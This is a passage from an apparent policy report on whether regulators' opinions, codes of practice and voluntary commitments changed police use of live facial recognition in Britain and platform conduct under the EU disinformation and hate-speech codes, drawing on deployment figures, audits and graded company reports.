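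The idea for the code came from an earlier use of facial recognition. In January 2016 Scotland's police inspectorate reviewed how officers searched stored photographs, and recommended considering an independent commissioner and a statutory code. An advisory group repeated the advice in 2018, and the Scottish Parliament passed the *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020*, which required a new commissioner to write the code. The pandemic delayed the appointment of the first commissioner, Brian Plastow, until April 2021. The code took effect on 16 November 2022, six years and ten months after the inspectorate's recommendation, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) describes it as the first of its kind in the world.

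The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Code of Practice* (2022) covers fingerprints, DNA, photographs and other data that can identify a person. Police Scotland, the authority that oversees it and the body that investigates complaints against it must all comply. This is a stronger duty than the one in the surveillance camera code for England and Wales, to which the police need only have regard. The code sets out 12 principles. Applied to a new system for matching faces, they would oblige Police Scotland to:

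- identify a legal basis that is clear enough for people to foresee how the police will use their data;
- show that the system is strictly necessary, meaning that it serves a pressing social need which less intrusive methods could not reasonably meet;
- explain why the benefits outweigh the effects on people's rights;
- publish assessments of how the system affects privacy, equality, human rights and the community;
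- make sure that the technology is scientifically valid and the matching algorithm free from bias;
- avoid "significant collateral intrusion", and give people a way to complain.

If a body breaks the code, the commissioner can issue a compliance notice. If the body ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse, the commissioner can report it to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court.

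Read literally, these principles would be hard for LFR to satisfy. Scanning thousands of people whom nobody suspects looks a lot like significant collateral intrusion, and probably no algorithm is completely free from bias. But the principles do not specify who may go on a watchlist or where the police may put cameras, and the Court of Appeal found the same two gaps in the surveillance camera code. The Scottish code also does not cover police forces that operate across the UK. If the British Transport Police, which already has access to LFR, used it at a Scottish railway station, Plastow would have no power to supervise it.

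The code has a good record on older technologies. By October 2025 Plastow had found no breaches, had upheld none of the six complaints he received, and had not needed to issue a compliance notice. His staff's checks relied heavily on police self-reporting, through 64 self-assessment questions in the first round and a letter of assurance in the second. But police practice did change after his office recommended an end to routinely taking biometric data from arrested children. Police Scotland largely restricted the practice to children facing charges for violent or sexual offences, and the number of children whose data it took fell by 7.5 per cent in the following year. This record is not evidence about LFR, because nobody was using it.

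Police Scotland has since moved closer to using LFR. In September 2025, after a public "national conversation", it signalled that it would continue work on the technology, with possible uses including the night-time economy and searches for missing people. In August 2026 the chief constable, Jo Farrell, told the justice secretary that the force was giving LFR "active consideration", and argued for using it against football disorder. Any proposal would need a business case and would go through the Scottish Police Authority's own process. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Live facial recognition under ‘active consideration’ for football disorder* that the force planned a demonstration for November 2026. Insiders described it as an internal exercise with no effect on the public, so a force can apparently try out LFR without scanning passers-by.

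The code probably did little to delay live facial recognition in Scotland. Modern Scot's *Police Scotland Reconsiders Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that a Scottish Parliament committee found in 2020 that the technology was unfit for police use, more than two years before the code took effect. Practical doubts may also have played a part. The Scottish Police Federation, which represents officers, saw "little point" in spending millions of pounds on the technology without new powers to remove face coverings, according to Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings*. The code's assessments would lengthen any approval process, but Police Scotland has not yet submitted a proposal.

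There is better evidence that the code could make adoption easier. Scottish ministers say that deploying LFR would be an operational matter for the chief constable, as long as the force complied with the code, data protection law and human rights law. In effect, they cite the code as a reason no new act is needed. Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, at first took a similar view. His office's 2025 statement *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* called Scotland's legal framework "comprehensive". By September 2026 he was urging ministers to pass a specific law like the one planned for England and Wales, although he still wanted the police to have LFR.

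Webster went further and called the code "a poor substitute for primary legislation". He thought it was unsettled whether the code would cover LFR at all, and that nothing prevented Police Scotland from buying and using the equipment. He also said the surveillance camera code had "proven to be a platform for LFR use" in England and Wales. A general code can therefore give the police legal cover for a technology that the code's authors never considered in detail. Plastow consulted on amendments to the Scottish code until September 2026, so there is still time to make it more specific.

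### The price of a pause

People who oppose a pause point first to the crimes the police would not solve. Rowley credits the Croydon pilot with a fall in crime, including violence against women and girls, and Plastow supports LFR partly because it could help protect them. A pause would have victims, though they would be hard to identify because nobody would know which offences a camera might have prevented. But arrest figures overstate the loss, because officers would have found some of those arrested by other means. The objection also does not apply to those who want a law soon but would let the police keep using LFR until then.

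Another reply is that lawmakers who act early have to write rules before they know much about the technology. Webster accepts that an act defining a particular technology would quickly go out of date. He would put principles such as necessity and proportionality in the statute and leave the technical details to codes, which a regulator could revise. This would help, but as Scotland's code shows, principles broad enough to outlast a technology also leave most of the decisions to the police. The reply has in any case grown weak for LFR in Britain. Lawmakers knew little about LFR in 2016, but by 2026 they had a decade of police use to study.

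The most practical objection to a pause is that someone must have the power to impose it. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended an immediate moratorium in 2019, but a committee cannot give orders to the police. Councils in Haringey, Newham, Islington and South Oxfordshire passed motions calling for bans, which Big Brother Watch itself describes as symbolic. In August 2026 Liberty, Big Brother Watch and six other groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police to ask it to halt its planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*), but the decision remained with the force.

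Parliament could order a pause, and a one-clause moratorium would be far easier to draft than a full set of rules. But it would need the support of a government that was buying LFR vans. Police Scotland held back by choice, without an order, and under Scottish ministers' reading of the law it can reverse that choice. It also lost little by waiting, because English and Welsh forces went ahead. Farrell cited other British forces' use of LFR when she made her case to the justice secretary, and she would have had much less to cite if every force had waited.

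### What should happen if the critics are right

If binding rules are necessary, we would expect regulators' opinions and voluntary promises to affect the details of a practice but rarely to end one that its users value. Trials would tend to become permanent. Platforms and AI developers would change their conduct most when a rule becomes enforceable, or shortly before, as they prepare for it. A company that kept an expensive promise for years with no law expected would be evidence against this view.

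If the claim about entrenchment is right, a statute, when it comes, should mostly authorise what people are already doing. The planned law for England and Wales will be a fair test. If it confines LFR to very serious offences, or requires outside approval for each deployment, Parliament will have shown that it can still restrict a practice after ten years. If it largely writes existing police policies into law, the critics will have a strong case that the law came too late.

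Supporters of a pause could also argue that stopping use would speed up legislation, because police forces that wanted the technology would have to press for a law. Scotland's experience does not support this. Its police have gone without LFR throughout, and Plastow is still asking ministers for a bill. But Police Scotland had no need to press for one, because ministers had told it that existing law was enough. The idea should be tested in the EU, where police cannot start using LFR until their own country's parliament has legislated.

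## Did regulators' opinions change what was deployed?

The Information Commissioner published an opinion on live facial recognition (LFR) in October 2019, when British police were trying it out in only a few places. This was early enough to influence most of the forces that later adopted it. The opinion was not binding, but it explained what the Data Protection Act 2018 already required. If a regulator's published opinion can shape how the police use a technology, this one had a good chance of doing so.

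### What the Information Commissioner asked for

Under the act, scanning a face to identify someone is "sensitive processing". The ICO took this to cover every face the software analyses, including those that match nobody and whose data the system deletes at once. People walking down a street can't validly consent to being scanned, so a force has to show that the scan is strictly necessary for police work, not just useful. The Commissioner thought that a search for a known terrorist or violent criminal in a specific area might meet this standard, but that scanning thousands of people to find a few people suspected of minor offences was much less likely to.

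Before each deployment, a force had to complete or update a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses. The assessment had to explain why less intrusive methods would not work and how the force would measure success. If the force found a high risk that it could not reduce, the law required it to consult the ICO before going ahead. The force also needed a policy document explaining how it complied with data protection principles and how long it would keep the data.

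The Commissioner expected watchlists to be small and to contain only accurate images that the police lawfully held. She doubted that forces could justify including people wanted for minor offences, or large numbers of people who had no reason to be near the cameras. She also worried about custody photographs, because the police had kept many pictures of people who were never convicted. She wanted forces to show a benefit to the public, such as the conviction of a serious offender, and not to judge LFR simply by the number of arrests.

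The timing weakened the opinion, which came a few weeks after the High Court ruled in favour of South Wales Police. The ICO had told the judges that the force had not adequately justified its choice of locations or explained why less intrusive methods would not work, but they found that the two deployments before them were strictly necessary. The Commissioner accepted the ruling but asked the police to meet a higher standard than it required. A force that read both the ruling and the opinion could reasonably have concluded that it only had to meet the court's standard.

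She also predicted that, without a binding code, forces would keep reaching different conclusions about what was necessary and proportionate, and that inconsistency and "compliance failures" would become more likely as more forces adopted LFR.

About three months later, in January 2020, the Met announced that it would move from trials to operational use. This did not go against the opinion, which did not call for a halt, so the opinion's effect should show in how forces used LFR, starting with the rules they were given.

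### The guidance that followed

Antony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, published much more detailed guidance, *Facing the Camera*, in November 2020. He wanted chief officers to publish policies limiting their own discretion over whom to look for and where. But he had no powers of inspection, audit or sanction, and the document describes itself as "guidance and not law". Porter also recommended that forces get their own legal advice, because he thought the legal framework was still somewhat opaque.

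The College of Policing issued national guidance on live facial recognition (LFR) in March 2022. Under the guidance, forces should use LFR only when less intrusive methods would not achieve the same results (College of Policing, *Live facial recognition technology guidance published*, 2022). Each deployment should be based on intelligence and have a set start and finish. Officers should review the watchlist beforehand, and the force should normally tell the public in advance.

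Most of this had been in the 2019 opinion. But the College said it had written the guidance in light of the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment against South Wales Police, and Porter had revised his own after the same judgment. The opinion may well have supplied some of the ideas, but the judgment gave the police a more pressing reason to write them down.

### What changed on the street

The Met's trials of 2016 to 2019 show what practice was like before the opinion. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), Fussey and Murray watched the last six of the ten deployments from beginning to end, sat with officers in the control room and read the force's internal documents. They found that few of the software's matches were correct and that officers were unreliable at checking its alerts. Most of the people the officers chose to stop were the wrong ones.

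The watchlists also sometimes led officers to stop people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. The officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the list. The Met based its community impact assessments for the deployments in Stratford, east London, on police statistics and intelligence, without asking the community.

False alerts have since become rare. Deployment records cited by the South East Londoner show that 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts were false in 2020, but only 0.56 per cent in 2025. The Met prefers to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. This measure also shows a large improvement, but it always gives a much smaller number because very few faces trigger an alert. Fussey and Murray noted that the choice between these measures explains much of the public argument about accuracy.

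The opinion had told forces to set a baseline for false matches and try to improve on it, but better software and a better choice of threshold probably did more to reduce them. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system in the summer of 2022, alongside five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Volunteers walked through the crowds while the police cameras recorded. The laboratory later ran the footage against test watchlists, so no officer stopped a volunteer by mistake.

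Mansfield (2023) reported in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that these tests produced the 89 per cent recognition rate and the false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, both at the software's default threshold of 0.6. An earlier version had a recognition rate of about 72 per cent and a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000. The new version's false alert rate fell to 1 in 60,000 when the watchlist had 1,000 images instead of 10,000.

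The choice of threshold also affected who was misidentified. There were no false alerts at 0.64 or above. They became more common at 0.58 and below, where Black volunteers had significantly more of them than white or Asian volunteers. The Met had used 0.55 in its ten trials, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge. The centre complained that the testing should have come before the deployments. The 2019 opinion had assumed that the police had dealt with any bias, but the test that could check this took place almost three years later.

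Some doubt about bias remains. At the default threshold, only seven volunteers triggered false alerts, too few to reveal anything but a large difference between groups. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. If half the people scanned had been Black and the software had treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 18 times. If two-fifths had been Black, this would happen about once in 80 times. The make-up of the watchlist could also affect the result, so ten cases can't show whether the software is biased, but they are a good reason to keep testing.

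Watchlists grew, contrary to the opinion. In the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, they had between 306 and 2,401 entries. By the time of the laboratory's report, the Met had been using lists of close to 10,000 images. It seems unlikely that the police had good reason to expect most of the people on such a list to be near one set of cameras on one afternoon. A long list is not necessarily unlawful, however, since London has many wanted people.

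Cambridge researchers also audited the South Wales and London LFR trials, and a South Wales trial of facial recognition on officers' phones, against minimum ethical and legal standards that they had drawn up from earlier research and expert feedback. All three trials failed. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) gave reasons including a lack of transparent testing for bias, no reliable human check and no clear remedy for people harmed. The audit supports the case for tighter rules but provides little evidence about the opinion's influence, because both LFR trials had begun before the opinion appeared.

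### The Croydon pilot

The most detailed recent figures come from Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at two places on the high street and switched them on only when officers were there to respond. The force ran 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026 and made 173 arrests, 37 of them for breaches of court-imposed conditions, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

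The table compares Croydon's arrest rate with those of other deployments. The Met's annual figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The Essex figures come from Gadget Review's *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns* and from a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The result for the railway police comes from Carter (2026), *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*.

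| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | More than 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Essex Police, August 2024 to February 2025 | About 1.3 million | 48 | About 27,000 |
| Essex Police, after restarting in April 2026 | 353,000 | 57 | About 6,200 |
| British Transport Police, London trial | More than 500,000 | 0 | No arrests |

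These differences matter a great deal for strict necessity. If forces have to justify scanning innocent people by what they gain from it, the first Essex deployments needed a justification about ten times as strong as Croydon's. The differences do not show which software is better, because the number of arrests also depends on the watchlist and the location.

The Croydon cameras also gave far fewer false alerts than the laboratory's tests might suggest. From 470,000 people, the police should expect about 78 false alerts at a rate of 1 in 6,000, or about eight at 1 in 60,000. The Met reported one. From the three million faces in the annual figures, they should expect about 500 or 50 at the same rates, and the Met reported ten. A threshold above 0.6 is a likely explanation, but it would also have made the system miss more wanted people. Neither set of police figures includes those misses.

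The Met said that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. These falls may be real, but the pilot can't show that the cameras caused them:

- The Met compared Croydon only with its own past, so the fall could partly reflect a wider trend. A similar town centre without cameras would have provided a check.
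- It chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places picked when their crime is unusually high tend to improve anyway.
- The year before was not free of LFR. The fixed cameras followed two years of temporary deployments, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026).
- Each operation brought extra officers to the high street, and their presence may have deterred some crime without any cameras.

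The cameras were also on for only about 100 hours (173 arrests at one every 35 minutes), a little over 2 per cent of the six months. The arrests could still have reduced crime at other times by taking prolific offenders off the street, but the Met would need a comparison area to show this.

A better test might assign the cameras at random among several similar town centres. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against live facial recognition, reports that a Cambridge study in Essex found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. Essex had far fewer arrests per face scanned than Croydon, so the result may not apply to Croydon.

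The Metropolitan Police still puts arrest numbers first, seven years after the Information Commissioner said they were not enough. It now also gives examples of offenders who went to prison, which is closer to what she wanted. Its announcement that live facial recognition would expand into the West End, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, also cited the Croydon arrests.

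### The force that stopped

Essex Police did stop using LFR for a while. It had commissioned Cambridge researchers to test its system, from the Israeli company Corsight. They used 188 actors, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The cameras recognised only about half of the actors on the watchlist, and were significantly more likely to recognise Black actors.

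This bias differs from the one in the London tests. A Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white person on the same list, but this does not mean that the system stopped more innocent Black people.

Essex Police last used its live facial recognition cameras on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The public learned why in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit telling the force to reduce the risks of bias and inaccuracy before using the cameras again. Biometric Update attributed the pause to the audit, whereas the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that the force had already paused after finding the risks itself. The ICO's version is more convincing because it had little reason to understate its own influence, although the prospect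 of an audit may have prompted the force to look for problems.

The National Physical Laboratory then tested the same software and found that it recognised 89 per cent of people on the watchlist, with a false alert rate of about 1 in 5,700. Differences in method help explain why the Cambridge researchers found that it recognised only about half. The laboratory reused images and footage collected in 2022 for its tests of the Met's software, whereas the Cambridge researchers tested the system as Essex had set it up. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says that neither study found a disproportionate number of false identifications, but that both found differences in how well the system recognised people from different groups.

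Essex Police resumed using facial recognition in April 2026, after a pause of almost eight months. The pause is the clearest sign in Britain that the standards in the 2019 opinion can affect deployment, but it required a scientific test and an audit of one force. Big Brother Watch says Essex had already scanned 2.5 million people with a system the force had not tested.

The police treated another bias differently. Forces use the Police National Database to search more than 19 million custody photographs after a crime. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces complained when a more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using a version known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the ICO was disappointed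 that nobody had told it about the bias. It therefore couldn't give an opinion on it.

### The forecast, seven years later

On 17 November 2026 William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said LFR deployments he had recently watched "show differences in practice between police forces". The Information Commissioner had predicted this in 2019, and the College had tried to prevent it with its guidance in 2022. Webster did not list the differences, but the Met's watchlists were about ten times as long as those typical of South Wales, and the number of people scanned for each arrest varied even more.

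Some differences between forces are reasonable, since London has more wanted people than Cardiff and different software needs different thresholds. The worrying differences are in whether forces test their systems before use and how serious an offence must be to put someone on a watchlist. In 2026 the ICO was still telling all forces to test routinely for bias, and it wrote that more specific legislation could make their practice more consistent.

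New forces keep adopting live facial recognition. Cambridgeshire's police scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough during their first use of it (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). The 2019 forecast was right about what would happen without a binding code, but this does not prove that a code would have made forces consistent, since a vague one would also leave them room to differ.

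### Orders against companies

Data protection authorities can issue orders as well as opinions. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, had not told people enough about this use of their data, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately.

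Service resumed about four weeks later. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it trained its models, given people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. No opinion on LFR had such a quick effect. But OpenAI went on training models on personal data, so the order changed the safeguards around the product more than the product itself.

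The penalties came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine and told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 while it considered OpenAI's appeal. The original order had worked without these penalties because OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market.

The ICO had less leverage over Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of face images from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. In May 2022 the ICO fined it just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Clearview, which no longer had British customers, appealed. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because the company served foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025, almost three and a half years after the order, the Upper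 Tribunal reversed the ruling on jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The board said authorities must judge case by case whether a trained model contains personal data. Developers often argue that it doesn't, but the board accepts this only if the chance of extracting someone's data from the model is insignificant. A developer may train on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data and does not override people's rights. If it trained a model unlawfully, later use of the model may be unlawful too.

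In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator raised concerns. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, citing the board's opinion in support. It started training in late May, after making its objection form easier to use and giving people more notice. As with LFR, the regulators had set conditions on the practice but had not forbidden it.

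## Did online platforms keep their voluntary codes?

Regulators' opinions and orders on personal data were backed by statute, but until 2025 the companies that signed the EU's codes on disinformation and hate speech could drop a commitment or leave a code without being fined. The two codes are therefore a good test of whether companies keep promises that no law enforces. The evidence is also unusually good, because outsiders graded the companies' reports on disinformation and tested how the companies handled hate speech.

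### How the disinformation code works

In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation, which platforms and advertisers had drafted themselves. The code quickly brought one improvement, in political advertising. Before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, the main platforms began labelling political ads in the EU and putting them in searchable online libraries. Anyone could then find out that Facebook had carried about 444,000 political ads in EU countries between March and September 2019, for which buyers paid about €31.5 million. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020) also found that progress was clearest in political advertising.

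In other areas it was hard to tell what the companies had achieved. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) gives many large numbers, such as the 2.19 billion fake accounts that Facebook disabled in three months, but most were worldwide totals that didn't reveal the effect in the EU. The signatories had not agreed on what counted as an ad about a political issue. Political ads on Facebook lost their "paid for by" label when users shared them. Researchers told the Commission that their access to data was "episodic and arbitrary".

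The Commission's press release, *Disinformation* (2020), said the code fell short mainly because it was self-regulatory. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the code had not held platforms accountable, as EUbusiness reported.

The signatories replaced the code in June 2022, following guidance from the Commission. The new version has 44 commitments, which state general aims, and 128 measures, which turn these aims into specific steps. For many measures, the code also lists the written answers or figures a company must report to show that it has complied.

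In commitment 27, for example, platforms promise to give approved researchers access to data through an independent body. Four measures require them to help set up this body, help pay for it, share personal data through it, and run pilot schemes until it exists. They must then disclose how much they have contributed and how many research projects have received data.

The largest platforms report every six months on a common template, so readers can compare them. But because each company chooses which measures to accept, it can keep all its promises while ignoring large parts of the code.

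### Grading the reports

The first full reports under the new code came out in early 2023 and ran to 859 pages. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) assessed the reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X). Two people independently coded each section, and Mündges and Park settled any disagreements. They graded the response to each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), and recorded whether the company had left out information the code required.

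The average grade was 1.9. At least some information was missing for 55 per cent of the measures that called for written information, and data were missing or unreliable for 64 per cent of the measures that called for figures. Twitter, which left the code in May 2023, had gaps in every measure and received the lowest possible average, 1.0. Even without Twitter, the proportions were 49 per cent for written information and 58 per cent for figures.

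Some answers did not address the question. When asked how it improved users' media literacy, Instagram described a campaign to teach young people about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote of its fact-checking labels that "we know this program is working", but gave little evidence. TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067 per cent of its monthly users, which Mündges and Park found implausible. Meta put the figure for its own platforms at around 5 per cent.

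The companies scored lowest on support for researchers (an average of 1.6) and fact-checkers (1.7). They scored highest on political advertising (2.2), but three of the five had opted out of most of that section, saying they banned such ads. Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked, but noted earlier research that had found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

These grades measure how well a company answered the questions, which may be quite different from how well it dealt with disinformation. A company could work hard against fake accounts but describe the work badly, or give a complete account of a scheme that hardly operated. The reports were also the companies' first attempt at a long and complicated template. But the companies had promised to report, so the gaps show that they broke part of the code, even if we can't tell whether they kept the rest.

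The signatories had promised to develop a better test within nine months of signing the new code: "structural indicators" that would measure whether disinformation was spreading less. They missed the deadline. The company TrustLab ran a pilot in three countries, searching each platform for keywords associated with disinformation and counting the false results. This allowed a comparison between platforms, but most people see what their feed recommends and don't search for disinformation by keyword. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators were still asking the signatories to put the indicators into practice, according to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025).

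The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers set up in 2020 with the Commission's backing, tried to judge the results of the platforms' measures as well as the companies' reports on them. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* covers eight commitments and seven services from January to June 2024. The researchers checked the companies' claims against other sources where they could, and 91 experts from 25 countries answered a survey about whether the measures worked.

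The experts thought the companies' efforts remained very limited. The reports had some strengths. TikTok, for instance, disclosed how many researchers in each country used its data tools, and Google had run experiments on the panels that show users fact-checks. Microsoft did badly on all eight commitments, although EDMO accepted that its services carry different risks. No company provided solid evidence that its measures had changed what users believed or shared. TikTok came closest, with figures on how often users decided not to share a post after seeing a warning.

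The survey has its own weaknesses. Many of the experts work in fact-checking, research or media literacy, which the code obliges platforms to support, so they had reason to want more from the companies. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and Meta's announcement during those months that it would end its US fact-checking programme may have affected how they judged its earlier work. The two evaluations are also not completely independent, since Park works for EDMO. Even so, both found that the companies described their policies at length but gave few figures on the effects, and readers can check this in the reports.

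### The withdrawals of January 2025

By January 2025 the Commission was preparing to bring the code under the Digital Services Act. Independent auditors would then check every year whether the largest platforms were keeping their commitments. Before the change, the companies reviewed the list of measures and chose which ones to remain committed to. The Commission published their choices on 22 January.

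Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the measures that 11 services accepted in 2025 with those they accepted in 2022. The organisation is a non-profit that has also signed the code. Its count of 132 measures includes four commitments that have no separate measures under them. The average number of measures accepted per service fell by 31 per cent, from 76.8 in 2022 to 52.8 in 2025.

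This average understates the change. More than half of the remaining measures, 28 out of 52.8, concern the running of the code itself, such as its website, task force and reports. Without these, the average fell from 44.5 to 24.8, or 44 per cent. Measures to support fact-checkers fell most, by 64 per cent, followed by those on political advertising (55 per cent) and research (52 per cent).

The table adds up measures across each company's services, so a measure that both Facebook and Instagram accepted counts twice. The grades are the ones Mündges and Park gave the reports from early 2023.

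| Company | Average grade | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | Not counted | Left in May 2023 | – |

Microsoft accounts for almost half of the total fall. The companies gave several reasons for withdrawing, some better than others.

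Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped all the code's measures on political advertising on the grounds that they did not allow political ads. This is reasonable for the measures on labelling, but a company that bans political ads still has to decide which ads are political and find those that break the ban. The code includes commitments on a shared definition and consistent enforcement. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors had evaded TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures but no longer promised to.

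Microsoft withdrew LinkedIn from all the fact-checking measures, which it considered out of proportion to the risks on the site. LinkedIn's own 2024 risk assessment contradicts this, rating election misinformation as likely, its severity as critical and the overall risk as high. A company can choose other ways to reduce a high risk, but the assessment listed work with external fact-checkers among the methods LinkedIn was already using.

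Google said the fact-checking measures were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube, and that it had other tools to help users judge what they read. It did not name these tools in the document announcing its withdrawal. Its claim of impracticability is hard to accept, because EDMO judged Google's fact-checking work in the first half of 2024 to be more systematic than that of its competitors.

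**Vague wording.** LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "critical thinking" were open to interpretation. But it had accepted the same terms in 2022, when no auditor was going to check its compliance. The terms are vague, and a company has good reason to avoid an audit that depends on how the auditor interprets them. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code's reporting elements make it easier to audit than the act's broad duties.

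TikTok kept some of its fact-checking commitments on condition that similar services kept theirs. Meta kept nearly all of its own for Facebook and Instagram, but said it would continue to assess whether they should apply. If Meta withdraws, TikTok may drop its conditional commitments too. Karnofsky proposed a similar escape clause for AI developers. Under such a clause, one company's withdrawal could release its competitors from their commitments.

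All the companies also withdrew from commitment 27, on the independent body for researchers. This may matter less than the other withdrawals, because researchers can now apply to the largest platforms for data under the Digital Services Act.

Upcoming audits probably explain much of the retreat. WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fall outside the act and its audits, each dropped only three measures, while Facebook dropped 16 and Instagram 17. But the messaging apps had accepted far fewer measures to begin with, so the gap is small in percentage terms (about 9 per cent against 14 or 15). Politics may also have played a part. A new American administration had just taken office, and Democracy Reporting International expected it to press for weaker digital rules in Europe. Both explanations weaken the hope that voluntary promises will hold until the law arrives, since in either case the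 companies withdrew when their promises were about to become more burdensome.

A company that withdraws a promise does not always change its conduct. Google could keep showing fact-checks without promising to, and a company that refuses a measure may still have to show regulators that its alternative works equally well. The count measures what companies were willing to be held to, which is useful to know when a government plans to make a voluntary code enforceable.

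### A simpler test for hate speech

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a three-page code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. Their main commitment was to review most reported posts within 24 hours and remove the illegal ones. The Commission used outside organisations, including anti-racism groups, to check compliance. For about six weeks in most years, they reported posts that they considered illegal under national law and recorded what happened. They first reported each post as ordinary users. If the company ignored the report, they reported the post again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a platform has agreed to prioritise.

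The table gives average results. The early figures come from the European Commission's *Progress on combating hate speech online through the EU Code of conduct* (2019), the 2020 to 2022 figures from its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), and the latest from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
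|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The improvement up to 2019 is the best evidence in this field that a voluntary code can work. The companies hired many more people to review posts, and by 2019 Facebook had about 15,000 worldwide. YouTube increased its trusted flaggers on hate speech from 10 organisations to 46. Before the code, users who reported hate speech rarely got a reply, but by 2019 they got one about two-thirds of the time. The code was not the only cause, however. Hate speech was already illegal in EU countries, and in 2017 Germany passed a law allowing heavy fines for large platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts.

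Between the 2020 and 2022 results, the share of posts reviewed within a day fell by 26 percentage points, and among the platforms tested only TikTok improved on its previous result. Yet the European Commission found every company "on target", including Twitter at 54.3 per cent, because the code required them to review only a majority of posts in time. This low target had been useful in 2016, when the average was below it, but it gave the companies no reason to keep reviewing 90 per cent of posts in time.

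A higher removal rate is not always better, since some reported posts may have been legal. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the organisations on 15.5 per cent of the posts they reported. Speed of review is a fairer measure of whether a company kept to the code, because it does not depend on whether the reported posts were illegal.

### What happened outside the tests

The companies knew roughly when the tests would take place, because the Commission gave them a broad period, though not the exact dates. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, surveyed and interviewed the organisations that took part. Most doubted that the results reflected the platforms' normal behaviour. One interviewee said that nobody in the relevant departments went on holiday during a test, and several organisations thought the platforms could detect a sudden burst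 of reports. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when they were being tested, but did not accept that this affected how they treated hate speech.

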